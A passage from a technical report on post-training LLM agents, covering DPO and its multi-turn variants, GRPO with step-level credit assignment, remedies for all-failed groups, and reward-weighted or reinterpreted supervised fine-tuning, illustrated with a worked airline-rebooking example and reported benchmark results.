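$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

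Substituting this expression for $r$ turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference model looks up the fee with probability 0.7 and rebooks at once with probability 0.3, and these actions score 1 and 0 respectively. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy looks up the fee 86 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it does so more than 99.99 percent of the time, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model is so small.

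Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for real text, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and both scores contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the judge's choice that contains only the policy and the reference model. Training the policy to make the recorded choices probable means minimizing

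$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. The developer needs no reward model and no new attempts during training. The price is that nothing scores responses outside the dataset, whereas a reward model can score anything the policy comes up with.

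### One step, and how a falling loss can mislead

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose one training step raises the log-ratio of the better attempt to 0.5 and lowers that of the worse one to −0.3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the difference inside the brackets is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, $\sigma(0.08)$ is 0.520, and the loss falls to 0.654.

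The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even while both attempts become less likely. If the log-ratios are −1 and −4, the difference scaled by β = 0.1 is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554, which is lower still. The table shows each outcome for starting probabilities of 0.30 for attempt A and 0.20 for attempt B.

| | Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of B | Probability of A | Probability of B | All other attempts | DPO loss |
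|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| A rises, B falls | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.654 |
| Both fall | −1 | −4 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 0.89 | 0.554 |

In the last row, the agent almost never makes mistake B, but it also does the right thing about a third as often as before. Most of the probability has gone to attempts that appear in no pair and may be worse than both A and B. This can happen because the same weights produce A and B, and the two contain nearly the same rebooking command, so training that suppresses the command in B may suppress it in A too.

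Tang (2026) observed this in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*. Tang trained a customer-service agent with 16 DPO settings and reports three in detail. In the run Tang kept, the preferred actions ended up slightly more likely than under the reference model, with an average log-ratio of +0.03. In the worst run they became less likely, with an average of −1.16, and the agent lost much of its ability to handle airline and shop tasks. Yet that run had the widest gap between preferred and rejected actions, 5.05 against 2.83 in the run Tang kept, and it ranked 94 percent of the pairs correctly, against 93 percent. A developer who watched only those two common measures would have picked the worst of the three runs, so it is safer to track the probability of the preferred actions as well.

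A common remedy is to add the supervised loss to the DPO loss, which rewards the policy for keeping the better attempt likely. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, used this combination in a method named PAPRIKA:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

In the table, the supervised loss on A is $-\ln 0.49 = 0.70$ in the middle row and $-\ln 0.11 = 2.20$ in the last row. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined losses are about 1.36 and 2.76, so minimizing the combined loss favors the middle row, where A becomes more likely.

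However, Tajwar and colleagues average the supervised part over all the agent's tokens, while the DPO part is a sum. With averaging, the combined loss in this example would favor the last row again if attempt A were longer than 15 tokens, and real attempts run to hundreds or thousands. The supervised part still pushes in the right direction, but with $\alpha = 1$ it gives much weaker protection on long attempts than a sum would.

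### What PAPRIKA gained from failures

Tajwar and colleagues trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on ten kinds of task that require gathering information, including Wordle, Battleship, and a customer-service game where the agent must find the cause of problems such as a beeping refrigerator. The model attempted most tasks 20 times, and a simulated player or a program determined whether each attempt succeeded. For each task, the researchers used the success with the fewest turns as the better trajectory and a random failure or much slower success as the worse one.

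Training on preference pairs can penalize wasted moves. In one game of twenty questions, the untrained model established that the secret animal lived in water and later asked whether it was a human. A preference pair can include that game as the rejected example.

The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on 17,181 of its own successes, then trained it with the combined loss on 5,260 pairs. Its success rate rose after the second stage on all four kinds of task tested. That supports the case for using failures but doesn't fully isolate their effect, because the second stage also gave the model more training and more exposure to its best successes. A stricter test would have continued the supervised training for equally long on the same successes.

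### What changes over many steps

DPO was designed for a single response to a single prompt. To apply it to an agent, a developer adds up the log-ratios of all the actions in each trajectory and, as in supervised fine-tuning, masks the observations. These observations are the software's replies, which have the same probability whichever policy is acting, so they cancel out of a correctly computed ratio.

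Masking does not solve every problem with chance, though. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) derives DPO for agents by treating the entire trajectory as one response. This is exact when the agent's actions fully determine the software's replies. But suppose the fee is $40 on half of all days and $60 on the other half, and customers are happier when it is $40. Under the formula for the best policy, more than half of trajectories would have a $40 fee, but no agent can change how often that fee occurs. Shi and colleagues accept that no loss can be exact in changing environments and offer theirs as a good approximation.

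A more practical difficulty is that attempts differ in length, often because a failing agent repeats itself. Suppose the better attempt has 5 actions, each with a log-ratio of +0.1, and the worse one has 30 actions, each with −0.1. The totals are +0.5 and −3.0, so six sevenths of the gap comes from making useless repetitions slightly less likely. The loss falls even though the agent has learned little about doing the task.

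Shi and colleagues propose a variant, DMPO, that averages over a trajectory's length and gives early actions more weight. Their derivation leads to a weight for action $t$, counting from 0, in a trajectory of $T$ actions of

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t - \gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. (The paper prints the numerator as $1-\gamma^{T-t}$. That leaves out a factor of $\gamma^t$, which its own derivation and its claim that a small $\gamma$ plays down later steps both require.) With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and ten actions, the first action has a weight of 1, the sixth about 0.37 and the last about 0.06. This helps if attempts usually go wrong early and the rest is noise. It would hardly help with an agent that researches a flight correctly for nine steps and then books the wrong day.

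The DMPO experiments used two open models with 7 billion parameters. Expert trajectories served as the better attempts, and the model's own attempts, full of repeated actions and meaningless words, served as the worse ones. DMPO beat plain DPO in eight of ten comparisons across WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. The gains were small, at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in one of the two comparisons it lost, DMPO trailed by more than that, scoring 0.433 against DPO's 0.474. In a separate test on ScienceWorld, DPO's performance fell rapidly as the worse attempts grew longer, while DMPO's stayed steady.

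Better data improved results more than the better formula did. Removing the garbled attempts and using only sensible failures as the losing side raised the score of a model trained with DMPO from 0.666 to 0.701 on WebShop and from 0.619 to 0.724 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. Sensible failures are more useful because they show the agent mistakes it might plausibly make again, while garbled attempts mostly teach it to avoid garbled output.

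*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes work on other multi-turn versions of DPO that raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of grade-school math problems from 77.5 to 83.9 percent.

### Spreading the blame

A comparison of whole trajectories shows only that one went better. If attempt D checks the fee correctly and then books Saturday by mistake, training on the pair of A and D should change only the booking. It nearly does here, because both attempts begin with the same fee lookup, which adds the same log-ratio to both sides and cancels. But real attempts rarely start with identical text. If the agent in D phrased its opening message differently, that message loses probability along with the wrong booking. Training also penalizes any sensible steps the agent took after the mistake.

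Truong and colleagues respond by matching steps from the two trajectories where the agent was in a similar situation, judging by its action, tool and notes. They then apply the DPO formula to each matched pair of actions. The weakness is that the matched situations are only similar, whereas DPO requires both responses to have the same context, because only then is $Z(x)$ the same for both. An action from a losing attempt may have been the right one in the situation the agent faced.

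Their way of choosing pairs also shows how easily a labeling rule can fail outside the tasks it was made for. They generate several attempts at a question, give 1 point for a correct answer, and subtract up to 0.05 for tool calls and up to 0.05 for length. That is a reasonable way to encourage efficiency on research questions, but on the Friday flight it would rank B above A because B skipped the fee check.

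### Pairs taken where two attempts diverge

A more direct solution is to build each pair from the point where two attempts diverge. The prompt is everything up to that point, and the two responses are the actions the attempts took next. For A and B, the prompt would be the customer's request, the better response would be looking up the fee, and the worse response would be rebooking immediately.

Tang extracted such pairs from an agent's existing records on τ²-bench, including a newer set of banking tasks. For each failed attempt, a program searched the successful attempts at the same task for a moment when the agent was in a compatible state, for example looking at the same reservation with the same goal and much the same information. If the search failed, the program compared the two transcripts message by message until they differed. It discarded near-identical actions and used the benchmark's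 own records of correct actions to remove misleading pairs, which eliminated 57 percent of the candidates from the shop tasks. After this filtering, 161 pairs remained.

Before this training, Tang had already improved the agent with ToolGraph, a system that suggests which tool to use next based on tool descriptions and past successes. ToolGraph raised the average reward over 375 tasks from 0.304 to 0.338, and training on the 161 pairs raised it to 0.355. The second gain is small and hard to trust, because Tang built the pairs from the same tasks used to test the agent and picked the best of 16 settings by its score on them. Even with these advantages, the agent got worse on 18 shop tasks while improving on 28.

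Two of Tang's failures may be more useful than the average. In an earlier version, the training pairs lacked the ToolGraph instructions that the agent saw in use, and training on them lowered the reward from 0.349 to 0.296. Preference pairs apparently have to match the prompt the agent will receive. The pairs also barely helped on the phone-company tasks. About half the attempts there used up all 50 steps looking up phone lines without acting, so they contained no wrong decisive action to contrast with a right one. Tang suggests supervised fine-tuning on examples of when to stop looking and act.

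*Davinci-Tool* found divergence points more cleanly, because its simulated environments can return to any earlier state. After supervised fine-tuning, the model attempted a task while the program saved up to ten points. The program then restored the environment to each point, let the model try two alternative actions, and had it finish the task after each one by always taking its most probable action. If one action led to success and the other to failure, they became a pair. Training then changed only the probabilities of those two actions, which averaged about 70 tokens each and followed a context of about 3,300 tokens.

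Because everything before the fork is identical, a difference in outcome can be attributed to the action at the fork more confidently than in Tang's method. The judgment still depends on this particular model, since an excellent action can be marked as the worse one if the model makes mistakes afterward. A program also decides what counts as success here, but its checks can include policy rules as well as final results, so it could produce the pair of A and B.

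The process yielded 1,150 pairs. On two parts of τ²-bench, the average score was 52.4 before any training, 85.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 88.2 after DPO. The gain from DPO came entirely from the shop tasks, where the score rose from 73.7 to 79.8 percent, or seven more tasks out of 114. On MCP-Atlas, a test with a wide range of tools, DPO raised the score from 52.8 to 56.2 percent, or three more tasks out of 89. Each gain could be due to chance, although scores rose on all three benchmarks the team used.

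Supervised fine-tuning raised the τ²-bench score about ten times as much as DPO did. The comparison favors supervised fine-tuning, which used about 26 times as many examples, all from a stronger model, and came first, when there was the most room to improve.

### When the losing side is not really worse

A preference pair is useful only if the rejected attempt is worse than the preferred one. In Tajwar and colleagues' version of *Minesweeper*, the program places the mines after the player's first move, so two attempts that start from the same empty board may face different puzzles. The losing attempt may therefore have been played better. The researchers conceded that, strictly speaking, such pairs should not be used for DPO, though they noticed no significant harm.

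*Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a 2025 workshop paper, compared DPO and its close relative, contrastive preference optimization, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. It tested them on a simple grid world and a shared-control racing task, both of which require planning ahead. DPO and contrastive preference optimization risked making the policy worse when they lacked valid losing examples. They also had trouble recovering several distinct ways of behaving well. For example, an airline's agent could learn to confirm a fee by looking it up but stop asking a colleague, even when that would also work.

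Adding an imitation term to GRPO made it more robust in some of the settings, much as PAPRIKA adds one to DPO. These tasks are small and artificial, and steering a race car is quite different from handling bookings. Still, the warning about losing examples is consistent with what Shi and colleagues found when they cleaned theirs.

Many developers repeat this process: they use the improved model to generate new attempts, build new pairs from them and train again. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes this loop mathematically for a relative of DPO and extends the results to DPO itself. It proves that under some settings the policy can swing back and forth indefinitely or collapse onto a narrow set of responses, and identifies others that keep it stable.

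Fresh attempts still have clear advantages. In a summarization task, Ziegler and colleagues compared a policy whose reward model learned once from the original model's summaries with one whose reward model kept learning from new comparisons as the policy improved. Labelers preferred the policy trained with new comparisons 71 percent of the time. Tajwar and colleagues chose DPO partly because it lets a developer collect data and train the model on separate machines, at lower cost, but they expected reinforcement learning on fresh attempts to produce a stronger agent.

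## The case for training on rewards from the environment

Preference training needs a judge to compare attempts, but in many environments a program can check each attempt. It can compare an airline's database after the attempt with the correct one, or run tests on a piece of code. Reinforcement learning uses such checks to score the agent's own attempts and make the successful behavior more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, and the agent may find ways of working that no demonstrator would have recorded.

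Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained an open model with 32 billion parameters this way in AppWorld, a simulation of nine consumer apps such as email and payments. In one task, the model must find in text messages how much the user owes two friends for a trip, then pay them. The reward was the share of automatic tests that an attempt passed. After training on only 24 scenarios, without demonstrations, the model completed 71.3 percent of the standard test tasks, up from 39.2 percent. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, completed 61.9 percent.

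The model also learned behaviors that nobody had specified. It looked up the apps' documentation about 60 percent more often and used words such as "assuming" about 30 times less often in its reasoning. Before training, it sometimes treated a user's friends on the payment app as the user's roommates, but afterward it looked for the roommates in the phone's contacts.

### The policy gradient

Let $R(e)$ be the reward for a trajectory $e$. The goal is to maximize the average reward over attempts that the policy itself makes:

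$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta}[R(e)]$$

To improve $J$, training needs its *gradient*, written $\nabla J$, which is the direction in which to change the model's weights. A small change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm. Applying this to every possible trajectory gives the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(e) \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{j-1})\Big]$$

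The sum inside the brackets is the same adjustment that supervised fine-tuning makes when it copies a trajectory. Reinforcement learning therefore treats each of the agent's own attempts like a demonstration and multiplies the adjustment by the reward. We can use the formula without knowing how the booking software works, because the software's replies don't depend on the model's weights.

An average over a few attempts is a noisy estimate of the gradient, so developers subtract a *baseline*, usually the reward of a typical attempt, from each attempt's reward. The difference is the attempt's *advantage*. Subtracting the same baseline from every attempt leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1. But it reduces the noise and makes below-average attempts less likely instead of ignoring them.

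### GRPO, step by step

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline. In 2024, researchers at DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses other attempts at the same task instead:

1. The policy makes $G$ attempts at the same task from the same starting point.
2. The environment gives each attempt a reward, $R_1, \ldots, R_G$.
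3. A program computes the mean $\bar{R}$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of these rewards, and gives attempt $i$ the advantage $A_i = (R_i - \bar{R})/\sigma_R$.
4. Every token that the agent wrote in attempt $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$. Observations receive nothing.
5. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

Two restraints keep the last step from changing the model too much. The first is *clipping*, which stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion since the agent made the attempt. With a limit of 20 percent, a token that started at 0.30 is no longer pushed up once it reaches 0.36, or pushed down once it reaches 0.24 if its advantage is negative. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, as in RLHF.

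Now take the four attempts to move a customer to a Friday flight if the fee is under $50:

| Attempt | First action | What happened next | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks up the fee | Rebooks for Friday | 1 | +1 |
| B | Rebooks for Friday | Reports the change | 1 | +1 |
| C | Looks up the fee | Refuses | 0 | −1 |
| D | Looks up the fee | Books Saturday | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training reinforces attempt B, which ignored the customer's condition, as strongly as attempt A.

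Worse, this update makes the agent less likely to check the fee. Three attempts begin by looking it up, but only one of them succeeds, and their advantages add up to −1, while rebooking at once gets +1. On average, the push toward checking is proportional to the success rate after checking minus the success rate after rebooking at once. As the agent stops making mistakes after the lookup, this difference shrinks toward zero, but it won't become positive unless some training tasks have a fee above the customer's limit.

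A stricter reward can correct this. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 only if the final state is right and the trajectory includes every essential tool call with the correct parameters. If the fee lookup is an essential call, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others. But an agent that rebooked first and looked up the fee afterward would still get a reward of 1, because the reward doesn't depend on the order of the calls.

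Dividing by the standard deviation is also questionable because it gives tasks that the agent almost always fails or almost always solves more weight relative to tasks that it solves half the time. In a group of eight attempts with one success, the sizes of the advantages add up to 1.75 before the division and 5.3 after it. In a group with four successes, they add up to 4.0 before and 8.0 after. LOOP, the method that Chen and colleagues used in AppWorld, skips the division. When they put it back, the success rate fell from 71.3 to 61.9 percent. They suspect that an agent learns more from tasks it can sometimes solve.

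### One score for many actions

In attempt D, plain GRPO gives the correct fee lookup the same advantage, −1, as the wrong booking. *T2SPO* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse problem in online shopping, where a successful purchase also reinforces a redundant search before it. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. The errors partly cancel over many attempts, because useless searches also occur in failed ones, but on long tasks this can take a great many attempts.

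One remedy is to compare individual steps. GiGPO, which Lang Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds states that several attempts at a task reached and compares what happened afterward. Attempts A, C and D all reached the point where the agent knew the fee was $40. From there, one attempt earned a reward of 1 and the other two earned 0. Ignoring a small discount for longer attempts, rebooking on Friday gets an advantage of +1.41, while refusing and booking Saturday each get −0.71. GiGPO adds these to the ordinary advantages for the whole attempt, so the lookup in D is still penalized, but less than the wrong booking. A later method, HGPO, also considers whether the attempts reached that state by the same route.

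Two customer-service conversations rarely reach exactly the same state, because people phrase things differently. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate progress from past successful attempts, labeling each state with the number of turns that were left. A separate prediction model, which they don't train further, uses these examples to estimate how many turns remain before success at each step of a new attempt. A search earns credit only if it lowers this estimate, for example from six turns to four.

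The table gives success rates for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The T2SPO results come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest come from *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* by Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026).

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.1 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
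| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| T2SPO | 74.7 | 83.6 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HGPO | 92.8 | 95.4 | 71.5 | 78.5 |

The gains from comparing steps are large in both environments, but the evidence for T2SPO is weaker. Zhang and colleagues took their GRPO results from an earlier paper, and they started their predictor with 128 trajectories from an already trained policy. With the smaller model, T2SPO's ALFWorld score also varied by about 10 points between runs, far more than its 1.9-point gain over GRPO.

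A developer can also write rewards for individual steps by hand, but rewards that look sensible can make the model perform worse. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30.5 billion parameters, on τ-bench's airline tasks and tested it on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, with four conversations per task. The model succeeded in 58.0 percent of the conversations before this training, and in 68.0 percent after training with a reward only for the outcome and advantages computed separately for each turn. When the researchers added 1 point for a tool call that matched the reference solution, 0.3 for any lookup, and 0.1 for any other change to the database, the success rate fell to 54.0 percent.

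They attribute this to conflicting signals for lookups. In failed attempts, the advantage for the outcome was about −0.87, which outweighed the small positive advantage for a lookup, so training discouraged lookups that the agent needed. Across 5,952 attempts, they found that lookups were about equally common in successes and failures. They cut the reward for lookups to zero, penalized database changes that weren't in the reference solution, and gave the outcome less weight. The success rate rose to 69.5 percent, or 23 more successes in 200 conversations than before training.

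It isn't clear how much of this was due to the step rewards. The researchers attribute 70 percent of the gap between 68.0 and 54.0 to a different learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The final gain over the outcome-only version was just three conversations. Plain GRPO also scored 54.0, but after 480 training steps rather than the outcome-only version's 60, and the team's smaller model got worse after about 70 steps.

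Choosing rewards by their correlation with success also brings back the problem with attempt B. If a fee lookup doesn't make the final database more likely to be correct, this procedure gives it a reward of zero unless the reference solution includes it.

### When every attempt fails

If all the attempts in a group fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task. The same happens when all of them succeed, but that matters less. If a model solves 1.2 percent of tasks on a single try, as the small model described earlier did on Terminal-Bench, at least 91 percent of its groups of eight would contain no successful attempt.

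Long tasks make this much worse. Yang and colleagues analyze an agent that must make a series of right choices and gets a reward only at the end. If the agent has a one-half chance of getting each choice right, a task with ten choices will take about 128 groups of eight attempts before the first success, and a task with twenty will take about 131,000 groups. Partial credit helps, where the environment offers it, because failed attempts can then differ in score.

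One remedy is to discard groups in which every attempt earns the same reward and make more attempts until some succeed. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this raised the ALFWorld success rate from GRPO's 72.8 percent to 84.9 percent. It doesn't help if the agent almost never succeeds. Another remedy is to include a known success in the group. For mathematics problems, *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds each group from one expert solution, three solutions by a stronger model and four by the model being trained.

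Yang and colleagues try to learn from failed attempts. In ALFWorld, one failing agent may open and close the same drawer for 50 steps while another searches the whole kitchen. If every attempt in a group fails, their method, CovGPO, ranks the attempts by the share of steps that led to an observation the agent had not yet seen in that attempt. If any attempt earns a reward, CovGPO uses the ordinary advantages instead. Adding CovGPO to GiGPO raised the smaller model's ALFWorld score from 86.7 to 92.2 percent, and adding it to HGPO raised the score from 92.8 to 95.7 percent.

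The ranking seems to work by encouraging exploration, since it is little help in identifying which failed attempt came closest to success. Yang and colleagues resumed 246 pairs of failed attempts from where they had stopped. Attempts in which the agent had seen more went on to succeed 4.5 percent of the time and the others 3.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The method is also more sensitive to the strength of the exploration signal than Yang and colleagues suggest. They call their setting of 0.3 a robust default, but at 0.5 the score fell to 78.3 percent, well below that of GiGPO alone.

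The most common remedy is to begin with supervised fine-tuning, so that the agent succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts. But imitation can also make those attempts too similar. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that, after training on ideal demonstrations, produce nearly the same attempt every time. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, GRPO again has no differences in reward to learn from.

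### Reward-augmented training

Several methods use a score from the environment to filter, weight or label the fixed examples in supervised fine-tuning. Some people call this *reward-augmented training*, as this report does, though the term has no settled meaning.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on its own successful attempts. If rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no baseline, failed attempts contribute nothing to the policy gradient and successful ones contribute the ordinary supervised gradient, so the first update on fresh successes is a policy-gradient update. This no longer holds for later updates on the same data, because the model has changed since it generated the attempts.

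Suppose a model produces successful attempt A 30 percent of the time, successful attempt B 20 percent of the time, and fails the rest. If it then learns to fit its successes perfectly, it will produce A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. The failures disappear, but A is still only one and a half times as common as B.

*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) compares training a PayPal shopping and account agent on its own successes with training it on GPT-5's. Language models played the customer and the software, and another judged whether the agent had achieved the customer's goal. The agent, an open model with 30 billion parameters, completed 65.6 percent of the test scenarios before training, 67.1 percent after training on its own successes, and 77.3 percent after training on GPT-5's. Both training sets came from the same tasks and passed the same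 filter, so the advantage came from GPT-5's data. With 51 test scenarios, the gain from the model's own successes could easily be due to chance.

Filtering a model's own attempts worked better in AppWorld, where the untrained model had more room to improve. One round raised the success rate from 39.2 to 47.9 percent. Many smaller rounds, with each new model making the next attempts, raised it to 58.3 percent. LOOP, which also learned from the failures and partial scores that a filter for complete success discards, reached 71.3 percent.

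A developer can keep every attempt but multiply its loss by a weight that depends on its reward $R$, commonly $e^{R/\beta}$. If the attempts come from the reference model, the policy that best fits the weighted data is the same ideal policy that DPO's derivation starts from, with the environment's reward as the score. With $\beta$ at 0.25, a perfect purchase in WebShop has a weight of about 55, one that earns 0.75 has a weight of about 20, and a complete failure has a weight of 1. Weighting keeps the nearly right purchase, which a strict filter would discard. However, it also makes the model imitate failures slightly, whereas GRPO trains the model away from them.

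The developer can also label each trajectory as high or low reward, train the model on both kinds, and request a high-reward attempt when the agent is in use. The model then learns from the failures what low-reward behavior looks like without adopting it by default. Zhong and colleagues did this with reference solutions and a variety of failed attempts. They then trained with a version of GRPO that requested high reward for some attempts in each group and low reward for others. They mixed the requests so that the attempts would differ enough for GRPO to learn from comparing them.

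They tested the two stages separately on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use:

| First stage | Second stage | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25% | 0% |
| Plain SFT | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Plain SFT | GRPO with labels | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| SFT with labels | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| SFT with labels | GRPO with labels | 85.00% | 48.75% |

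Most of the improvement came from changing the supervised stage. Using labels only in the second stage didn't help, presumably because the model had not learned what they meant. There were only 80 test tasks, so the final gain for Llama was two tasks, but the 25-point gain for Qwen from labeled supervised training is too large to dismiss as chance. That gain may partly come from the additional data, since plain supervised fine-tuning did not include failed attempts.

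### Supervised fine-tuning written as reinforcement learning

The connection between the two methods holds even when a person or another model supplied the demonstrations. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the supervised update as a policy gradient. Let $y^*$ be the recorded answer to a task $x$. The direction in which supervised fine-tuning moves the weights is

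$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 if the model's own answer matches the recorded one exactly and 0 otherwise. The fraction takes the place of the reward. If the model would write the recorded answer 1 percent of the time, the reward for doing so is 100, and the two factors cancel. Jiang and colleagues conclude from this that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of reinforcement learning, so techniques developed for one may work for the other.

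The reward in this formula is very different from an environment's. After training with LOOP, an agent made 100 attempts at one AppWorld task and succeeded in 98, using 94 different sequences of commands. The environment rewarded all 98 successes. An exact-match reward would have rewarded only attempts that reproduced the recorded solution word for word.

Wu and colleagues blame the division by probability for much of supervised fine-tuning's trouble with new problems, because it concentrates training on answers to which the model assigns low probability. Gan and colleagues go further and call the result "gradient explosion," which is an overstatement. Supervised training uses the recorded answer whether or not the model would have produced it, so the factor of 100 never appears on its own. If a recorded token has probability $p$, the push on its score (the number that the model converts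 into a probability) is $1-p$. That is large compared with the push reinforcement learning would give the same token, but it cannot exceed 1.

*Dynamic fine-tuning*, which Wu and colleagues propose, multiplies each token's loss by $p$ and treats that factor as a constant during the update. This cancels the division and changes the push to $p(1-p)$:

| Probability of the recorded token | Push in SFT | Push in dynamic fine-tuning |
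|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Dynamic fine-tuning gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. Wu and colleagues tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 15.9 before fine-tuning, 18.0 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 31.6 after dynamic fine-tuning.

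*Importance-weighted fine-tuning* starts from a different argument. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, observe that imitating successful attempts raises a lower bound on the model's success rate. The proof uses the fact that $v \geq 1 + \ln v$ for any positive number $v$. Let $v$ be the ratio between an attempt's probability under the current model and its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here the policy that produced the data. Then, with 0-or-1 rewards,

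$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e)} R(e)\right] \;\geq\; \text{constant} + c\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{successes}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(e)\big]$$

where $c$ is that policy's success rate. The last term is what supervised fine-tuning on successes maximizes. At $v = 1$ the two sides of the inequality are equal, but at $v = 5$ the right side is only 2.6, so the guarantee gets weaker as the model moves away from the policy that made the data. This is also a reason to collect new attempts after each round of filtering.

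Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting some examples more than others. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives their weight as the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the recorded action, limited to between 0.2 and 1.8. If the reference policy gave an action probability 0.30 and the model now gives it 0.45, the weight is 1.5. Training thus puts more weight on demonstrations whose actions are already more probable under the model than under the reference policy.

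Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that dynamic fine-tuning gives examples more weight as they become more likely, which makes them more likely still. The model then drifts away from its starting point and concentrates on fewer and fewer examples. To counter this, their method, anchored fine-tuning, keeps the factor $p$ but adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.

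In a test on medical questions with 10,000 training examples, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.4 percent before training, 33.4 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 29.2 after dynamic fine-tuning and 42.0 after anchored fine-tuning. The anchoring penalty didn't always help. With 30,000 mathematics examples, anchored fine-tuning scored 27.2, compared with 27.7 for dynamic fine-tuning. Gan and colleagues also found it worse than ordinary supervised fine-tuning on some tests. On college mathematics problems, for example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4 percent with anchoring and 36.5 percent with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

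*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) changes the baseline instead. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has a baseline of zero, so every demonstration counts equally. The paper sets the baseline to the model's current success rate on the task, so a demonstration gets a weight of 0.05 if the model solves the task 95 percent of the time and a weight of 1 if the model never solves it. This gives more weight to difficult tasks, whereas dynamic fine-tuning gives less weight to difficult tokens.

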